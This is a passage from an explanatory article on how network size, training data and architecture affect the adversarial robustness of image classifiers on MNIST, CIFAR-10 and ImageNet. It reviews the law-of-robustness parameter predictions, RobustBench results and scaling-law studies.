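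Khromov and Singh found, on both MNIST and photographs, that as they widened their networks, the Lipschitz constant rose until the networks could just fit the training data, and then fell. The fall agrees with the direction of the law, and the earlier rise does not conflict with it because those networks did not yet fit the data. Khromov and Singh also shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels on CIFAR-10 and found that very wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones. They did not test the rate √(nd/p) or use adversarial training.

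*The Price of Robustness* tested its version of the law for classifiers by measuring the average distance from an image to the decision boundary. Its MNIST networks had four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units. The four-layer networks had about 150,000 to 14 million parameters, which covers the full range Bubeck and Sellke predicted. All the networks reached at least 99% training accuracy, and the average distance grew with width. They used step functions as activations, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant to compare with the original law. The paper leaves open whether such laws fail in practice when the effective dimension is small.

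Borji described his MNIST results as support for the law, but he measured accuracy under attack, not Lipschitz constants. He too noted the mismatch between L2 and L-infinity.

### The prediction for ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke applied the same reasoning to ImageNet, which they describe as 14 million images of roughly 200,000 numbers each. They assumed that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than 200,000 and concluded that good robust models would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. That range corresponds to an effective dimension of about 700 to 7,000. At the time, researchers training networks for robustness on ImageNet used 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke therefore raised the "tantalizing possibility" that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

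The assumed dimension is much higher than the available measurement. Pope and colleagues estimated 26 to 43 for ImageNet, which Bubeck and Sellke cite as about 40. With 43 dimensions, 14 million images would require about 600 million parameters, and some existing networks already had that many. Nearest-neighbour estimates are probably too low, but tripling the dimension would raise the requirement to only 1.8 billion parameters.

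It is also unclear which number of images to use. The full ImageNet collection has 14 million, but the standard training set has about 1.2 million. Using the smaller number reduces the estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters to about 1 to 9 billion, and also using an effective dimension of 43 reduces it to about 50 million. The formula can therefore give anything from 50 million to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, before allowing for noise, constants or logarithms.

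## Network size and robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. The most widely used version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million larger training photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual L-infinity budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, about a tenth and a twentieth of the MNIST budget. Robust accuracy is still much lower than on MNIST, partly because photographs contain many intermediate pixel values, which threshold filters cannot protect.

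On CIFAR-10, a jump like the one on MNIST appears with one type of network but not another. Once networks are large enough to train, making them larger usually improves robustness somewhat, but more and better training images tend to help more.

### Width experiments on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues compared only two network sizes on CIFAR-10. Both were residual networks, which have skip connections that add a block's input to its output. The wide network had ten times as many filters in most layers, and therefore roughly a hundred times as many parameters. After PGD training, the narrow network had 79.4% natural accuracy and 43.7% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. The wide network had 87.3% natural accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, a gain of 7.9 points in natural accuracy but only 2.1 points in robust accuracy.

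The extra width helped much more on the training images, cutting the average loss under attack from 1.11 to 0.0218. A loss that low means the wide network misclassified at most about 3% of the attacked training images, yet it misclassified 54% of the attacked test images. Its main problem was therefore generalization, and more capacity to fit the training set could hardly have helped.

Two sizes are too few to show a jump. Ye and colleagues trained two networks at five sizes each on CIFAR-10, as they had on MNIST. One was a plain network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, and the other was ResNet-18, a standard residual network, scaled down to as little as one sixteenth of its normal size. They also pruned larger networks to each smaller size. Each cell below gives natural and then robust accuracy in percent, and the "pruned" columns show the most robust pruned network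 of each size.

| Scale | Plain, direct | Plain, pruned | Residual, direct | Residual, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 / 10.00 | 53.30 / 32.41 | 57.16 / 34.40 | 64.52 / 38.01 |
| 2 | 55.03 / 33.29 | 62.10 / 35.55 | 71.16 / 42.45 | 73.36 / 43.17 |
| 4 | 65.01 / 36.30 | 70.59 / 37.93 | 77.35 / 44.99 | 78.85 / 47.19 |
| 8 | 72.80 / 37.67 | 71.93 / 39.00 | 77.26 / 47.28 | 81.83 / 48.00 |
| 16 | 74.91 / 38.65 | | 82.71 / 49.31 | |

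The plain network behaves like the MNIST network. At scale 1 it collapses to a constant classifier, which scores exactly 10% because every class has the same number of test images. At scale 2 it reaches 33.29%, and after that it improves slowly. The scale-1 network is large enough for the ordinary task, since natural training gives it 74.84% natural accuracy. It is also large enough to be robust, since networks pruned to scale 1 reach 31% to 32%.

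The residual network's accuracy rises from 34.40% at scale 1 to 49.31% at scale 16 without a sharp jump. The largest gain, 8 points, is between scales 1 and 2.

The number of parameters does not explain the difference. The layer sizes that Ye and colleagues list give the plain network 62,006 parameters at scale 1 and 244,962 at scale 2, so the jump falls in almost the same range as on MNIST. But the residual network at scale 1 has only about 45,000 parameters (taking "one sixteenth" to mean its width), fewer than the plain network that collapsed, yet it is slightly more robust than the plain network at scale 2, which has five times as many.

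Skip connections are one likely reason. Another is batch normalization, which Ye and colleagues used in the residual network but not in the plain one. Both make networks easier to train in general. Ye and colleagues did not test them separately, so we can't tell which prevents the collapse.

Size matters more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST even when no network collapses. Pruned residual networks reach 38% at scale 1, 11 points below the full network at scale 16. On MNIST, the corresponding gap was about 3 points. Some of this gap may still come from training, because pruning beat direct training at every size where both were possible. (Ye and colleagues chose the moment at which to record each network's accuracy by its loss on the test images, so all of these figures are probably slightly too high.)

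### Larger networks with the same data

The idea that robustness on photographs needs large networks is older than the MNIST experiment. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues took Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, and multiplied the number of filters in every layer by factors between 0.5 and 2. They trained each version with and without one-step attacks, and measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on unaltered ones. With adversarial training, this ratio rose steadily with width and came close to 1 at double width, while without it the ratio was highest at a medium width.

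Those ratios near 1 apply only to one-step attacks. Wider networks were also mostly more robust to multi-step attacks, but the trend was less clear, with some exceptions, and no network came close to a ratio of 1. At normal width, one multi-step attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 7.5%.

In 2019, Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille trained much deeper networks, with up to 638 layers, on ImageNet against multi-step attacks. Robust accuracy kept rising at depths where extra layers hardly improved the accuracy of normally trained networks.

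RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, makes later CIFAR-10 results easier to compare. Most leading entries are WideResNets, residual networks whose names give their depth and width. WideResNet-70-16, for example, has 70 layers, is 16 times as wide as the basic version, and has 267 million parameters.

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues submitted four networks from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. With only the CIFAR-10 training images, WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14%, and a shallower network with about 185 million parameters reached 56.82%. Adding extra photographs to the training set raised WideResNet-70-16 to 65.87%, a gain of nearly 9 points. With the extra photographs, WideResNet-28-10, which has about 36 million parameters, reached 62.76%, about 3 points below WideResNet-70-16, which is about seven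 times larger.

Two papers from 2021 replaced the extra photographs with images from generative models, which can produce as many as researchers want. Their RobustBench results, in percent, allow comparisons by network size and training data.

| Generated images | 11 million parameters | 36 million | 267 million | About 415 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 56.66 | 60.73 | 64.20 | 64.58 |
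| 100 million | 58.50 | 63.38 | 66.10 | |

With 1 million generated images, increasing the network from 11 to 267 million parameters added 7.5 points, and increasing it further to 415 million added only 0.4. Using 100 million images instead added 2 to 3 points at each size. Size looks more important than the amount of data here, but the images came from an early generator. In 2023, another group trained the 36-million-parameter network on 20 million images from a better generator and reached 67.31%, more than the 267-million-parameter network reached with 100 million of the older images. The training settings also differed, so better images may not explain the whole gain.

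### Scaling laws for adversarial training

The leaderboard compares networks that different groups trained in different ways. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied size and data systematically on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images from generators of different quality. In nearly all runs the network saw each image only once. They then fitted the loss with a formula in the number of parameters N and the number of images D:

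L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the images. The formula predicted the losses well for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues left out of the fit.

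Such a fitted law can show how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training images. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the number of images, D, so a smaller network can train on more images with the same computation. Bartoldson and colleagues found that, with good generated images, the best use of ten times as much computation was about 3.6 times as many parameters and 2.7 times as many images. With the poorest images, it was 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many images, because extra poor images help less.

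Given the computation used to train them, the best networks of the time were too large for their training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters using the same amount of computation as the leading WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million, but on more images. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the larger one. When they tried several sizes with this amount of computation, accuracy fell as the networks grew. So even if a larger network is more robust when trained on the same data, it can be less robust when trained with the same computation.

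Their own best network, WideResNet-94-16, was larger still, with about 365 million parameters. It reached 73.71% after training on 500 million images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It still led RobustBench in April 2026.

The law has no jump, but the study could not have detected one because its smallest network has 6 million parameters, about a hundred times as many as the plain network that collapsed in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

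Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however far researchers scale up. To see why, they looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team classified about 64% of these correctly on average. If people could classify all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like something else. Without those, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

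Three people from the same team are a small sample, and the match with the predicted ceiling could be partly luck. But if the attack changes some pictures of horses so much that they show something else, no network can classify those images correctly, regardless of its size or how much data it is trained on. The team estimates that even reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as their best network used.

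### Larger networks or longer training

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to combine, have recently overtaken WideResNets in adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of vision transformer for different numbers of epochs, counting 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, as one epoch.

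| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | About 86 million | 2,000 | 71.31 |
| ViT-L/2 | About 300 million | 2,000 | 72.17 |
| ViT-B/2 | About 86 million | 6,000 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | About 300 million | 10,000 | 74.97 |

The last figure seems to be the highest robust accuracy reported for CIFAR-10 at this budget. The middle two rows compare the effect of a larger network with that of longer training. Each training step takes about 3.25 times as long with the larger network, so switching to it increases training time about as much as tripling the number of epochs. The larger network gained 0.9 points and the longer training gained 1.2. Each figure comes from a single run, so this small difference may not be real, but the larger network showed no advantage here over longer training.

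The data made a far larger difference. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the smaller transformer for 1,000 epochs and changed only the share of generated images, so the network size, number of training steps and training compute stayed the same. Robust accuracy under PGD was 56.85% with only the 50,000 original photographs, 73.56% with only generated images, and 73.77% with nine generated images for each original. Training on mostly new images, instead of the same photographs a thousand times, added about 17 points.

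### Data and robust overfitting

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert argue that data are the main limit on robust performance. They measured certified accuracy under L2 attacks instead of accuracy under L-infinity attacks. Each layer of their networks has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too, and certification follows directly from its scores. If the correct answer's score exceeds all others by more than 0.2, no perturbation with an L2 length up to 36/255 can change the answer.

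They trained these networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. To keep computation constant, they doubled the number of epochs whenever they halved the data. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy. Adding computation without more data also helped, but much less, and its effect levelled off. Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes) followed the same pattern, except that accuracy on MNIST flattened as it neared 100%.

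Prach and Lampert then tested whether their networks were too small. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one for 3,000 epochs without the usual random cropping and flipping of images. Both fitted the training set robustly, and the fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even for perturbations of L2 length 1, seven times the usual budget. Both were much less accurate on test images. The networks were therefore large enough for the data they had, though Prach and Lampert expect that larger networks would help if there were far more data.

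One reason robustness takes so much data may be that the patterns that generalize best are too faint to survive an attack. Prach and Lampert looked for such patterns using principal components, which are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 of these components.

- The first 16 components contain about 72% of the variation. Robust networks could fit the training images using only these, but even an ordinary network reached only about 43% test accuracy.
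- Without the first 512 components, only about 2% of the variation remains. An ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy.
- With the first 16 and everything after the 512th, ordinary test accuracy was 86%, but robust test accuracy was only 35%.

An ordinary network can use the faint components, while a robust one has to learn from the strong ones, which generalize less well.

They also proved that this can make robust learning impossible with limited data. Their task, much like Nakkiran's, has random bits, an arbitrary label for each combination, and a small extra number that reveals the label. With 22 bits there are about 4.2 million combinations, so 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Once an attacker has erased the extra number, a classifier can only guess on the rest, so its expected robust accuracy is below 51% for every learning method and network size.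 Schmidt and colleagues had proved a milder gap in data requirements for simpler distributions.

Ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also produces this gap between training and test images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that robust test accuracy often peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust training accuracy keeps rising. Stopping at the peak avoids this drop. Overfitting may help explain why the wide network of Mądry and colleagues gained so little over the narrow one, since a network that can fit nearly all the attacked training images can also overfit more.

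### When extra capacity does harm

Some studies found that extra capacity reduced robustness unless the training or the layout changed too. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) reports that with the same training settings, wider networks had higher natural accuracy, but their predictions changed more often under attack. As a result, accuracy under attack can stay the same or fall. The paper suggests putting more weight on stability when training wider networks. With this change, a WideResNet-34-15 reached 60.65% on RobustBench.

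*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that making the last group of layers smaller can improve robustness. A standard WideResNet has three groups of layers, and the number of filters doubles from each group to the next, so the last group has about three quarters of the parameters. Much of the increase in parameters in a larger network may therefore be where it is least useful.

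On ImageNet, a larger network can also need a stronger attack during training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes a family of transformers trained against one-step attacks. The largest, XCiT-L12, did better than the medium-sized version against 10-step PGD, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.78%, which the paper calls "sub-par". After training against a two-step attack, the same network reached 47.60%.

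In all three cases, the larger network could be made to work better. These cases are evidence that adding parameters is not enough, but not that large networks are inherently fragile.

### Architecture and size on ImageNet

The number of parameters is a poor guide to robustness across different types of ImageNet network. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit for robust training, includes a benchmark of adversarially trained networks at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The worst is VGG13, an early design with about 133 million parameters, which reached 23.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best is Swin-B, a transformer with about 88 million parameters, which reached 47.42%. When both networks had a little over 20 million parameters, a transformer beat a ResNet-50 by 4.3 points.

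Even small changes in design can affect robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports that several networks became significantly more robust when their first layer, which cuts the image into patches, was replaced with a few convolutional layers. Across a range of sizes, the modified networks were the most robust of those tested.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, across networks from ResNet-50 to a transformer with about a billion parameters, the success rate of attacks fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. That average covers random perturbations, masks laid over the image, and ordinary image corruptions. None of these methods searches for the worst perturbation within a small budget, so the trend is little evidence of how size affects the robustness that adversarial training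 provides. The networks also differed in their training data.

### The prediction of 10 to 100 billion parameters

The largest adversarially trained ImageNet classifier published so far seems to have about 1 billion parameters, well below the number Bubeck and Sellke predicted good robust models would need. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained this network, a transformer called ViT-g, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. The largest earlier ones had about 200 million parameters. ViT-g reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the previous best.

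Adversarial training at this scale takes a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues did most of it on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, with one-step attacks. A short second stage used full-size images and three-step attacks. In a test with a smaller transformer, shrinking the images in the first stage cut that stage's computation to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points.

The gain of 11.4 points does not measure the effect of size alone. The network had five times as many parameters as its largest predecessors, and it also trained on DataComp-1B, which has about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web, a thousand times as many as the standard ImageNet training set. On CIFAR-10, changing only the data had added more than 11.4 points.

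Bubeck and Sellke did not define a good robust model, so whether the prediction has failed depends on the standard used. It has failed if 71% is good enough, because a network with a tenth of the lowest predicted size has achieved that. If a good model has to be almost as accurate under attack as without one, nobody has built one at any size, and nobody has tried with 10 billion parameters. Researchers still mostly work with much smaller networks. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) used four robust classifiers as its main models, and the largest two, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, have about 200 million parameters each.

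The reasoning behind the prediction is less accurate than the predicted number. For 1.3 billion images and the same assumed dimensions of 700 to 7,000, the formula nd gives roughly 1 to 9 trillion parameters, a thousand times or more the size of ViT-g. ViT-g does not violate the law of robustness, because it has fewer parameters than training images and probably has not memorized the noise in their captions. But robustness can therefore improve a great deal without the fit that the law assumes, and adding data then helps even though it raises the number of parameters the formula gives.

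CIFAR-10 allows the formula to be tested on networks that are already large enough to satisfy it. With 50,000 training images and all 3,072 pixel values counted as separate dimensions, nd is about 154 million. WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters but reached only 57.14% robust accuracy when trained on those images alone.
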